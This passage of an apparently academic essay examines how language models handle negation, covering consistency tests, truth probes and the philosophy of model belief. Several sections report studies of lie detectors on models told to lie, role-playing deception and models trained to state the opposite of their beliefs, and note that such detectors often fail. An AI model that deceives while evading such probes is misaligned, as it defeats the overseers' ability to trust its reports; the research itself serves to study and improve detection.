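The table's two rows for Qwen show results from different methods. With one method, the model appears to reject both a statement and its negation in two cases out of five, while with the other it appears to accept both in one case out of ten. Since the model and the questions about the labels are the same, a large part of the inconsistency comes from how Li and colleagues extracted the answers. Anyone who wants to say what the model "really" holds about a label must first say which method counts.

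Jev does much better on this test, but when it assigns a probability to each of the three labels separately, the probabilities add up to 1.14 on average instead of 1. A system can be nearly consistent about a sentence and its negation but less consistent with three possibilities.

Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, report the best result. They had GPT-5, a reasoning model, estimate the chances that Biden or Trump would win various states, a task psychologists had given to Americans before the 2020 presidential election. The human participants' probabilities for the two candidates in a single state often did not add up to one, even though they judged both in the same block of questions. GPT-5's added up almost perfectly. But the task pairs "Biden wins Ohio" with "Trump wins Ohio" and does not use the word "not". These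 are contraries with hardly any middle case, like "present" and "absent" in the experiments with apes. The result shows that GPT-5 can divide a probability between two rivals, but not what it would do with "Biden does not win Ohio".

### Open questions with "not"

Newer models do worse on questions that don't call for a "yes" or "no". Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and, separately, "What is *not* the capital of Spain?" A model that answers "Madrid" both times in effect affirms that Madrid is the capital and that it is not.

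Among questions it had first answered correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer when the question was negated in 52 per cent of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 40 per cent, and the six open-weight models in 37 to 71 per cent. When the models did change their answers, the new answer was nearly always in the right category, such as another city. More surprisingly, the six open-weight models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it. One would expect a model that is sure Madrid answers the original question to be better at avoiding it when the question is negated.

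These figures are striking, but the questions are unusual. Hardly anybody wants to know what is not the capital of Spain, so a hearer may well assume a slip and answer the question the speaker probably meant. Yoon and colleagues checked that their questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but that doesn't make them natural. Ruth's neighbour would want to ask the model to repeat the question before he concluded anything from "Madrid". But a charitable hearer has no obvious reason to be more ready to assume a slip when she is more confident of the answer, unless her confidence makes the question look like a mistake.

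### Rewording the question

The neighbour had to avoid "Isn't the shop open on Sunday?", because a "yes" would mean that it is open. The same problem explains some of the worst failures of language models. Hasan and colleagues tested 29 models, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, on inferences with words such as "probably" and "might". In one item, they told the model that Savir must be at the party and then asked whether it is true that he will probably be there. In another version, they asked whether it is *false*. Pooled over all the models, accuracy was 71 per cent with "Is it true that …?", 58 per cent with "Is it false that …?" and 29 per cent with "Does it not follow that …?"

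Hasan and colleagues then compared "Is it incorrect that …?" with "Is it not correct that …?", and "Is it invalid to conclude that …?" with "Is it not valid to conclude that …?" They scored the answers as if both questions in each pair meant the same thing. The last column of the table shows the same answers to the "not" questions scored the opposite way, as if "Is it not correct that …?" meant "It is correct that …, isn't it?"

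| Model | "Incorrect" or "invalid" | "Not correct" or "not valid" | "Not" questions, scored the other way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 82.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6% | 13.7% | 86.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.2% | 29.8% | 70.2% |

A model that was confused by "not" would score about 50 per cent. Scores of 14 to 21 per cent suggest that the first three models nearly always took the question in the other sense, which is the usual one in English. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. It seems to account for almost all of the collapse in these models, which reflects a failure to guess the intended meaning of the question more than a failure to understand negation.

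"Is it false that …?" is not ambiguous in this way, but there is another problem with the scoring. Suppose the model is told only that Savir *might* come. Asked whether it is true that he will probably come, it should answer "no", because the premise doesn't imply that he will. Hasan and colleagues then count "yes" as the right answer when the model is asked whether it is *false* that he will probably come. But the premise doesn't imply that he is unlikely to come, either. Someone who answers "no" to both questions may mean that the matter isn't settled, as Adler's students might about the atoms in their table.

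The strongest model in the study, Gemma 4 31B, fits this description. On invalid inferences, it was right 98 per cent of the time when the question was affirmative and 37 per cent when it was negated. Yet it scored almost 100 per cent when asked whether drawing a conclusion was valid, or whether it was invalid, where answering "no" to both would be a plain mistake. The two gpt-oss models did worse on those questions than on the ones about truth and falsity, so this explanation cannot account for all the results. It does mean that some of the "contradictions" in the pooled figures are not contradictions.

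### A lean towards "yes" or "no"

A model that answered "yes" to everything would affirm every sentence and its negation, and its answers would not show whether it understood either. Some small models come close to this. In the tests by Hasan and colleagues, Qwen3 0.6B was right on about 94 per cent of the questions whose correct answer was "yes" and about 10 per cent of those whose correct answer was "no". Larger models are less biased, and not always towards "yes". Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 10 points higher on the "yes" questions, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4-mini scored 25 and 34 points higher, respectively, on the "no" questions.

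Hasan and colleagues support their case with a strong correlation (−0.82) between the size of a model's lean and the lower of its two scores. Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because the lower of two numbers is always their average minus half the difference between them. Better evidence is that the lean remains when they leave out all the negated questions. Only 10 of the 29 models then score above 50 per cent on their weaker side, compared with 9 before, and the models with the strongest leans stay near the bottom, so negation reveals the lean in those models but doesn't cause it.

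The study of labels by Li and colleagues allows a more exact test. Exactly one of three labels applies, so in any consistent set of answers the probabilities for "the label is X" must average one third, and those for "the label is not X" two thirds. Qwen's first-word probabilities averaged about 0.24 and 0.50. Li and colleagues also expressed "not X" without the word "not", by asking whether the label was one of the other two. That average should also have been two thirds, but it was about 0.43. All three averages were too low, which means the answers leaned towards "no". The shortfall was largest for the question that contains no negation, so the word "not" can't be the only source of the errors.

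But the lean varied, so it could not be corrected by subtracting a constant from every answer. The average miss was 0.48 for the label "entailment" and about 0.11 for "contradiction". When Qwen wrote its probabilities down instead, it leaned slightly towards "yes". The lean is not much like a person's habit of agreeing with whatever anyone says, because its size changes with the subject and its direction changes with the method.

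Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models tend to agree regardless of what they are asked. He gave five models questions about legal texts, first as a choice between two options, A and B, and then as a yes-or-no question about A. In English, all five answered "no" more often than they had chosen B. GPT-4o, for example, chose B 1,265 times and answered "no" 2,145 times, out of 3,394 answers. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

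Braun concludes that in English the models lean towards "no" whether it means agreeing or disagreeing, but his counts don't support this for the case where "no" means agreeing. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" amounted to choosing A. GPT-4o had earlier chosen A 2,129 times, so if only the form of the question had changed, it should have said "no" about that often. It did so only 1,476 times, and the other four models also said "no" less often than they had chosen A. Braun reports an increase because he compares these answers with the earlier choices of B. The models seem to have leaned against the option that the question put forward, not towards the word "no". GPT-4o sided with A 1,417 times when asked whether it agreed and 1,476 times when asked whether it disagreed. These totals can hide differences on individual clauses, but they are close to what a negation-consistent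 model would produce.

Arcuschin and colleagues also suspect a lean towards "yes" or "no". They counted a pair as a failure only if, besides the gap in accuracy, the model's answers to a whole group of similar questions leaned one way and its errors on the pair went the same way. Their failure rates are therefore conservative, but they cannot be used to tell how much inconsistency a lean explains, because they exclude any inconsistency that runs against it. Letting the models answer "N/A" reduced the failures slightly for most of them but did not eliminate them, whereas a similar option removed the bias that Street and Kingstone found in people.

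A lean of this kind could also arise late, after a model has processed the negation correctly. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, report something similar in open-weight models, whose internal components often process a negation correctly even when the answer is wrong.

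## Whether belief can be read from a model's internal states

If a model can process "not" correctly and still answer wrongly, its answers are a poor guide to what it computed before answering. Researchers have therefore tried to use the numbers a model computes while processing a sentence to tell whether it treats the sentence as true.

A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers. The list for the last token of a sentence can draw on everything before it, so it is a natural place to look for signs that the model has computed whether the sentence is true.

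A probe is a small separate program that takes one of these lists and returns a number between 0 and 1. To train one, researchers run the model on many sentences they have labelled true or false, save the lists, and adjust the probe until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds up the results. If we picture each list as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the weights pick out a direction in that space, which researchers call a truth direction. The further a point lies along that direction, the higher the probe's output.

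A probe that labels its training sentences correctly may be detecting something that merely correlates with truth in those sentences. Suppose they are all like "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy". The probe could label them perfectly by detecting whether the city and the country belong together. The same feature would give the wrong answers for "Paris is not in France" and "Paris is not in Italy". Negated sentences are therefore a hard test, because adding "not" reverses a sentence's truth value and changes little else.

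### Training on labelled sentences

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It’s Lying*, built a probe from labelled sentences as follows:

1. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as cities, companies and chemical elements. They made most of the false ones by swapping in a fact about something else, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34".
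2. They ran two models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B, on the sentences and saved the lists of numbers from five of the 32 layers.
3. They trained a small neural network on the lists for five of the topics.
4. They tested it on the remaining topic, so that it could not succeed by learning facts about one subject.

At the best layer, the probe correctly classified 71 per cent of the sentences for OPT and 83 per cent for Llama 2. When prompted for a verdict with a few worked examples, OPT was right only 54 per cent of the time. Azaria and Mitchell also retrained the probe on randomly shuffled labels. It matched only 62.5 per cent of those training labels, compared with 86.4 per cent of the real ones, so the original probe had not simply memorised its training labels.

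The results give little evidence about how the probe handles negation. In a short list of further examples, it gave 0.03 to "Humans don't need water" and 0.08 to "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress". Both sentences are false, so the low scores are correct, but a probe that gave a low score to anything containing a negation would have done just as well.

Two philosophers, Levinstein and Herrmann, then ran the missing test in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (preprint June 2023, journal version 2025). They rebuilt the probe for LLaMA 30b, a model with 60 layers, and negated sentences from the collection, for example changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated sentences were true. The table gives the accuracy of the best of ten probes on scientific facts.

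| Layer | Original sentences | Negated sentences, no negated training set | Negated sentences, with a negated training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 83% | 41% | 53% |
| Fourth from last | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| Eighth from last | 81% | 37% | 60% |

For the last column, they added the original facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training sentences. The training data then included the affirmative version of every test sentence, but the probe still did little better than guessing. Results for sentences about companies were similar.

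A probe that ignored "not" would have scored about 18 per cent on the negated facts, because it would have been wrong wherever it had been right on the versions without "not". The scores of 37 to 41 per cent suggest that the probe detected a mixture of features, only some of which changed when "not" was added.

Levinstein and Herrmann think that more negated training sentences would improve the scores without solving the underlying problem. Researchers can only train a probe on sentences whose truth they are sure of, and in such sentences many other properties correlate with truth. The probe might have learned to detect "is true and easy to verify online" or "is accepted by scientists" instead. These properties differ from truth on the questions where a probe would be most useful, such as whether a higher minimum wage causes unemployment.

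This argument shows that a high score doesn't prove that a probe has found truth, but it doesn't show that the probe has found something else. Researchers can also rule out some of the alternatives. Testing a probe on widely believed falsehoods would distinguish truth from common belief, just as testing it on negated sentences distinguishes truth from whether the words belong together. But researchers can't rule out every alternative, because the list is endless.

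### Looking for opposite values

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. They reasoned that truth has a structure that few other features share, because a sentence and its negation have opposite truth values. Their method looks for a direction on which the two sentences in each pair receive opposite values:

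1. Take a yes-or-no question and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Run the model on both versions and save the list of numbers for each.
3. Average the lists for all the "Yes" versions and subtract this average from each of them. Do the same for the "No" versions. This is meant to remove the difference that the words "Yes" and "No" make by themselves.
4. Train a probe on the pairs so as to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible.

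If the probe gives *a* to one member of a pair and *b* to the other, the loss for that pair is

(*a* + *b* − 1)² + (the smaller of *a* and *b*)²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two values add up to one. The second, the confidence loss, is there because a probe could otherwise satisfy the first by giving 0.5 to everything. Suppose a probe gives 0.8 to "The shop is open on Sunday" and 0.5 to "The shop is not open on Sunday". The consistency loss is 0.3², or 0.09, and the confidence loss is 0.5², or 0.25, for a total of 0.34. Other values give other totals:

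| Value for "open" | Value for "not open" | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows with a total of 0.0001 show that the loss is the same whichever sentence gets the high value. The method sorts sentences into two groups without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, so no probe could score below 50 per cent.

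On average over five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71 per cent of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer, were right 67 per cent of the time, and a probe trained on labels was right 84 per cent of the time. In one model, UnifiedQA, putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt reduced the accuracy of the model's answers from 80 to 71 per cent but did not reduce the method's accuracy. The method had apparently found something in UnifiedQA that was more stable than the model's answers.

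The confidence loss makes the method better suited to finding truth than to finding belief. Burns and colleagues say the loss can be read as the law of excluded middle, but someone can believe neither a proposition nor its negation. Adler's students had no opinion about the atoms in their table, so the best values for them would be 0.5 and 0.5. A probe that gave those values would have a loss of 0.25, whereas one that gave near-certainty either way would have almost none. Levinstein and Herrmann also point out that the loss pushes the probe towards 0 or 1 even if the model is only mildly confident.

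### What else has opposite values

The table of four kinds of weather shows why truth is not the only feature with a low loss. A sentence and its negation have opposite values in every row, so a probe that gave each sentence its value on a dry, calm day would have zero loss even if it was raining. The values don't have to fit any possible situation, because the loss compares each sentence only with its own negation. Ten unrelated pairs can receive opposite values in 1,024 ways, all with zero loss.

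Levinstein and Herrmann give a more worrying example, "is believed by most people". If most people have a view on every question and do not contradict themselves, exactly one member of each pair has this property. A probe that tracked common opinion would then have as low a loss as one that tracked the truth. Their other example, "is true and commonly believed", is weaker. As they say, the probability that a sentence has this property and the probability that it lacks it add up to one, but the loss compares the probe's values for a sentence and its negation. If a truth is little known, neither it nor its negation is both true and commonly believed, so a probe that tracked this property would give both a value near 0, and its loss would be near 1.

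The simplest feature a probe could track instead of truth is whether a sentence contains "not". A probe that gave 1 to every affirmative sentence and 0 to every negated one would have zero loss. Levinstein and Herrmann found nearly this result when they tried the method on LLaMA 30b with literal negations. At the fourth layer from the end, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average of 0.99 and negated ones an average of 0.01, although only about half of each were true. Its loss was 0.003 and its accuracy was 57 per cent. Across their training runs, accuracy ranged from 50 to 57 per cent.

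Subtracting the averages should have prevented this, and for a linear probe it would have. After the subtraction, a linear probe's weighted sum has the same average in both groups of training sentences, so it can't be high for all of one group and low for all of the other. But the probe in these results had a hidden layer of 100 units, which can separate two groups with the same average if they differ in some other way. The result is therefore less damaging to the linear version of the method, although Levinstein and Herrmann report similar outcomes with other set-ups. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes the more general point that the most prominent feature left after the subtraction need not be knowledge.

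### Two directions instead of one

A year after the preprint, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation for the failures on negated sentences. They worked mainly with a version of Llama 3 8B and found two directions that separate true sentences from false ones. Along the general direction, true sentences lie on the positive side, with or without "not". Along the polarity-sensitive direction, true affirmative sentences lie on the positive side and true negated sentences on the negative side. They model the list for each sentence as the average for its topic, plus or minus a fixed amount in each direction:

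| Sentence | Truth value | General direction | Polarity-sensitive direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | + | + |
| Paris is in Italy | false | − | − |
| Paris is not in Italy | true | + | − |
| Paris is not in France | false | − | + |

The last column has a plus for every sentence that mentions Paris and France together. So the polarity-sensitive direction indicates either whether the sentence would be true without "not" or only whether the two places belong together.

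A probe trained on affirmative sentences cannot distinguish the two directions, because their signs always agree in such sentences, so it learns their sum. Suppose the directions are at right angles, with an amount *g* along the general direction and *h* along the other. The probe's score is then *g*² + *h*² for a true affirmative sentence but *g*² − *h*² for a true negated one. It therefore classifies negated sentences correctly if *g* is larger than *h*, does no better than chance if they are equal, and gets them backwards if *h* is larger. With *g* = 1 and *h* = 2, for example, a true affirmative sentence scores 5 but a true negated one scores −3.

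Bürger and colleagues trained probes on affirmative and negated sentences together and tested them on topics left out of the training. Their method was right 94 per cent of the time, an ordinary linear probe 95 per cent and the method of Burns and colleagues 85 per cent. They also had the model play roles, such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem. In this small test of 49 clear lies and 55 clearly honest replies, their method told the two apart with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 79 per cent for the ordinary probe.

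These results don't explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did so badly even after they added negated sentences to the training set. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suspect that the cause was the model Levinstein and Herrmann used. Bao, Zhang and colleagues trained probes on affirmative sentences and tested them on the negated versions in eight Llama models. The probes succeeded on none of the six topics in Llama 2 7B, four in Llama 3.1 8B, and all six in the most capable model, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. But they counted a probe as successful if it ranked true sentences above false ones more often than chance, which is a very weak standard.

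In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) repeated the test at every layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on simple affirmative sentences could sort other affirmative sentences into true and false almost perfectly from the fourth layer. Between the fourth and tenth layers, it classified almost all the negated versions the wrong way round, but by the middle layers it got them right. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for nearly four times as much of the truth-related variation as the general one. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had looked, the two were about equal, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more. The probe's results on negated sentences thus improved as the general direction gained share, as the calculation with *g* and *h* would lead one to expect.

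Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two directions reflect a stage in the model's processing. On their account, the model first represents something about Paris and France, and only later combines it with "not". But this may not be true of every model. Levinstein and Herrmann looked only at the last nine layers of LLaMA 30b, where this step should have been complete, and their probes still failed.

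### How reliable the probes are

A probe that handles negation may still fail in other ways. Poulis and colleagues found that the truth of sums and of sentences that require counting can be read only from later layers, and that probes trained on simple facts do not transfer well to harder tasks. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) attributes what looks like a representation of truth to "superficial resemblance" in its subtitle. Poulis and colleagues say that study tested probes on corrupted sentences, and they agree that such probes are more fragile than earlier work assumed.

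Probes can also fail when a model is role-playing. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false views, such as a conspiracy theorist. They tested eight probes from earlier work, and many failed to flag the falsehoods, especially when true and false answers came from the same character. Bürger, one of the researchers, had reported 94 per cent accuracy on lies two years earlier.

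In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, as judged from their written reasoning. Detectors that relied on internal states did much worse on these models than on models simply told to lie. Another model that read the written reasoning was still 82 per cent accurate. Cooney warns that this figure is partly an artefact, because the same reasoning was used to establish what the models believed. He concludes that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about a model's beliefs.

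### Four standards for a belief

A probe could be accurate without having found a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with a man whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The man can forecast prices very well by reversing whatever his uncle says, but the forecasts are not his uncle's opinions, and his uncle does not act on them. The early layers of Llama 3.1 8B are similar, since anyone could sort the negated sentences into true and false by reversing the probe's outputs.

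Herrmann and Levinstein's later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), proposes four standards that an internal representation should meet to count as a belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires that what we read from the representation be mostly true on subjects the model should know about. Herrmann and Levinstein require this because they think a belief should help explain the model's success. Negation matters here because, if the test sentences include no negated ones, a feature such as whether the terms in a sentence belong together can be mistaken for truth.

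*Coherence* is the standard most directly concerned with negation. If we read from a model that it strongly believes Paris is in France, we should be able to infer that it strongly disbelieves that Paris is not in France. The method should also work for sentences joined by "and" or "or", and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change the result. The probe that merely detected "not" shows that coherence between p and not-p is far from enough on its own.

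*Uniformity* means that one method of reading the representation should work for every subject. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a direction that flipped from one subject to another would count as two methods. By the same reasoning, a direction that flips when a sentence contains "not" falls short of the standard, while the general direction in the middle layers does better. Herrmann and Levinstein justify uniformity as useful to people who want to measure beliefs, but they admit that a model could track truth in a more piecemeal way, so a lack of uniformity is weak evidence against belief.

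*Use* requires that the model rely on the representation in producing its output, in a way that suits a belief. Researchers can test this by altering the model's internal numbers. For example, they could ask a model what to take out in the rain, then shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, that is some evidence of use. But a model that was trying to mislead would use its beliefs differently, so researchers must know something about its aims to predict how its output should change.

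A model can fail to use a representation of truth even if a probe handles negated sentences perfectly. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six open-weight models before and after post-training, the later stages of training that turn a model into an assistant. In every model, a probe could tell true sentences from false ones almost without error, including negated sentences. Yet before post-training, several of the models answered questions about negated sentences poorly because their answers did not draw on this information. Post-training largely corrected the answers. Until then, the representation in these models met the standards of accuracy and coherence on negated sentences but seems to have had no influence on their answers.

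### What a consistent probe shows about understanding

Some of a probe's consistency may come from its own training. Burns and colleagues train the probe to give opposite values to p and not-p, so when it does, we learn only that the model's internal states contain some feature on which the two differ. The LLaMA 30b probe that detected "not" was almost perfectly consistent, but that is not evidence that the model understood anything about the earth or the sun.

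A probe with hidden layers can do the negating itself. Suppose a model's internal state records only that Paris and France belong together and that the sentence contains "not". The probe can learn to combine these two pieces of information and label the sentence correctly, even though the model has not yet combined them. A linear probe can't, because the weight that raises its score for "Paris is in France" also raises its score for "Paris is not in France". Poulis and colleagues found that a linear probe trained only on affirmative sentences sorts both kinds correctly in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, so it is reasonable to think that the model has combined the information itself.

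This result still doesn't show understanding on the discrimination reading. On that reading, understanding that the shop is open means knowing how an open shop differs from one that is not open. Each sentence about a real city tests only the actual case, and a model could have learned which sentences are true without learning what would make them false. A better test would change the case, for instance by first telling the model that the shop has just started closing on Sundays. According to Poulis and colleagues, a 2025 study by Schouten and colleagues found that putting a premise before a sentence can change whether a probe classifies it as true. That is the right kind of evidence, provided that the classification changes when the premise bears on the sentence and stays the same when it doesn't.

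The operator reading also requires the model to reason with not-p when nobody has said that not-p is true. To test this with Frege's sort of inference, one could give a model the conditional "If the cup is not full, someone has drunk from it," shift its internal representation of "The cup is not full" from false to true, and see whether it now concludes that someone has drunk from the cup. Shifting the representation of an unrelated sentence should not lead it to that conclusion. Bürger and colleagues list altering the two directions and observing the effect on a model's output as future work.

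A probe that fails is even harder to interpret. Anyone who had looked only at the seventh layer of Llama 3.1 8B would have concluded that the model gets negated sentences backwards, but it gets them right a few layers later. A failure shows only that this probe could not detect the truth of these sentences at this layer. The model may still represent it elsewhere or in another form.

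## Attributing belief to a language model that contradicts itself

People who doubt that language models understand anything often point out that the models contradict themselves. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein describe critics who think that a model which agrees with contradictory statements in different conversations is only repeating patterns from its training text. If understanding p requires understanding not-p, this objection seems to become a proof that the model doesn't believe p. The argument is that a model which says "yes" to both p and not-p doesn't understand not-p, so it doesn't understand p, and so it doesn't believe p.

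How much the proof matters depends partly on what else a model would need to have beliefs. If something else already prevented models from having beliefs, their contradictions would be irrelevant.

### Predicting text and tracking the truth

Researchers call a model "pre-trained" if it has only learned to predict text. Most chatbots then go through fine-tuning. In one common method, people rate the model's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones.

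Murray Shanahan warns against careless use of "believes" in *Talking about Large Language Models*. A pre-trained model may continue "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with "Burundi", but it continues "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little star" in the same way, and completing the rhyme is not knowledge of any fact. Shanahan concludes that the model itself does not make judgments, because it only estimates which words are likely to follow others.

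Levinstein and Herrmann, whose probes did badly on negated sentences, still think this argument is mistaken. An investor may care only about her profits, but she needs beliefs about companies to make any. In the same way, keeping track of what is true may help a model predict text. They regard the question as largely empirical, because some environments give a creature no advantage for having accurate beliefs, or any beliefs at all.

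*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) grants that a model's internal states may represent the world, but objects that a representation need not be a belief. The example of the investor does not answer this objection. If you are not the head chef of a French restaurant, you would be mistaken to believe that you are, but not to imagine it. The states of a pre-trained model are supposed to help it predict text. Suppose a shop no longer opens on Sundays, but most websites still list its old Sunday hours. A model that represented the shop as open would predict those websites well, and the representation would not be a mistake by the standard of the model's training. The investor, by contrast, is mistaken about a company that fails even if she makes money from it by luck.

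Hofweber and colleagues think that if raters reward true answers, fine-tuning may give a model's internal states the function of being true as well as useful. Connecting the model to a camera might do the same, and so might training it on text that the developers chose for its truth. They conclude that pre-trained models do not generally have beliefs but that fine-tuned ones may. They admit that raters can only reward what they take to be true. This worries me less than it seems to worry them, since parents who correct a child have the same limitation. But raters also reward answers for being helpful, concise or elegant, and it may be hard to tell whether a particular internal state has the function of being true or of making answers good in one of these other ways.

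### Irrational or not a believer at all

Hofweber and colleagues ask whether a self-contradictory model is irrational, like a person with contradictory beliefs, or whether standards of rationality don't apply to it, just as they don't apply to a toaster. Their answer again depends on training. A pre-trained model learns from text that contradicts itself, so it may be performing well when it contradicts itself too. But a model fine-tuned for truthfulness ought to be consistent, because two contradictory beliefs cannot both be true.

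One way to measure how strongly a model believes p is to look at its possible answers to "Is it the case that p?" Let *A* be the total probability of the answers that assent, such as "yes" and "yeah", and *D* the total probability of those that dissent. The model's credence in p, or degree of belief, is then *A* / (*A* + *D*), which leaves out answers that do neither. Suppose a model assents to "The shop is open on Sunday" with probability 0.72, dissents with probability 0.18 and otherwise avoids the question. Its credence is 0.72 / 0.90, or 0.8. If it is equally likely to assent to or dissent from "The shop is not open on Sunday", its credence in that negation is 0.5.

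These credences add up to 1.3, and Hofweber and colleagues deliberately allow that. In their view, credences in p and not-p that add up to one are something rationality demands of a believer, not part of what having a credence is. The demand rests on a theorem of James Joyce's about accuracy. Measure inaccuracy by taking the distance of each credence from the truth (1 if the proposition is true, 0 if it is false), squaring it and adding up the results:

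| Credence in "open" | Credence in "not open" | Inaccuracy if the shop is open | Inaccuracy if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.245 | 0.845 |

The second pair is more accurate whatever the shop does. Joyce proved that for any credences that break the laws of probability, there are others that are more accurate however things turn out. A model that aims at the truth therefore has a reason to be consistent, but if it fails to be, it still has beliefs, even though it is irrational.

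The formula would wrongly count a general lean towards "no", like the one in the experiments with three labels, as low confidence in everything. Hofweber and colleagues also point out that nobody can tell from an inconsistent pair of answers whether a fine-tuned model has failed to be rational or has succeeded in learning inconsistent text. They propose training models on artificial text whose consistency researchers control.

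Some writers contrast language models with human beings, who they say learn from a world that contains no contradictions. This contrast seems overdrawn, since people also learn a great deal from newspapers and neighbours that contradict one another. But a person can sometimes find out which source is right by going to look.

### Going to look

That ability is central to Shanahan's view. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he explains that he never meant to make a metaphysical claim about what belief is. He is concerned with when the word "belief" is appropriate, and he thinks it originally applies to situations in which someone finds something out and changes what she says and does. In his example, a person can look into a pot to see whether it is full of water, but a chatbot that only exchanges text cannot. Shanahan thinks the word needs fewer caveats as developers add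 images, web searches, the ability to run programs and finally a body.

Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question differently, into whether models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They think the evidence for representation is strong. One of their examples is a small model that other researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes of its internal states classified each square as black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

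Goldstein and Levinstein leave the second question open. They do not count the lack of a body against models, since a person who lived entirely through text could still have beliefs, and models that write software now make plans, test the results and revise them. But users set these systems' goals, each session starts from nothing, and small changes to a prompt can change what a model does. They call this last problem potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, and sketch two replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs. Or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the answers, and the model sometimes says what it does not believe.

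One can measure how unstable models are. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they gave the model 16 prompts asking for probabilities, decisions and bets. From some of the answers they inferred a single number, which they treated as the model's degree of belief and used to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put the answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable.

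Smolin and Wilder also consider a model that gives an event a 60 per cent chance but turns down a bet on it at odds of two to one. Mismatches like this were much rarer in the most capable models. In some weaker ones, both answers still depended on a single number, but the model converted it into probabilities and bets using scales that didn't match. So answers that appear to conflict may still express one underlying degree of belief.

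### Whether a model asserts anything

A model contradicts itself only if its outputs mean something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that they don't. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". It is a cricket bat, and everyone who hears her assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still call her statement false, because she was talking about an animal. Her intention determined what she said. They extend the point to all words, since the same sounds could belong to many languages, and a speaker's intentions help determine which one she is speaking. "There is something in the boot", for example, means one thing in British English and another in Canadian English. They hold that models have no such intentions, so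 their outputs mean nothing, although people can still learn from them.

If language models' outputs are meaningless, a model that prints "yes" to both a proposition and its negation has not contradicted itself. The argument from meaninglessness therefore can't be combined with an argument from contradictions. It also doesn't show by itself that models lack beliefs. As Goldstein and Levinstein note, a person who sounds out French sentences without knowing French may not mean anything by them, but she still has beliefs.

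Other writers disagree about whether models can assert anything. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) reports the argument that chatbots cannot, because they have neither beliefs nor intentions, and adds that not everyone accepts it. That argument cannot help settle whether models have beliefs, since it assumes that they don't. *The Polite Liar* (2025) takes the opposite view, that models can make assertions. When a model that cannot see the calendar says "The meeting is at 3 PM", the paper treats this as an assertion that claims knowledge the model does not have.

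*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses a compromise, "quasi-assertion", for speech that may inform people as an assertion does, even without an intention behind it. One of its examples is a computer's announcement over an airport loudspeaker. If passengers heard that their flight was at gate 4 and then that it was not, they would be right to complain of a contradiction, but they would not conclude anything about how well the loudspeaker understood "not".

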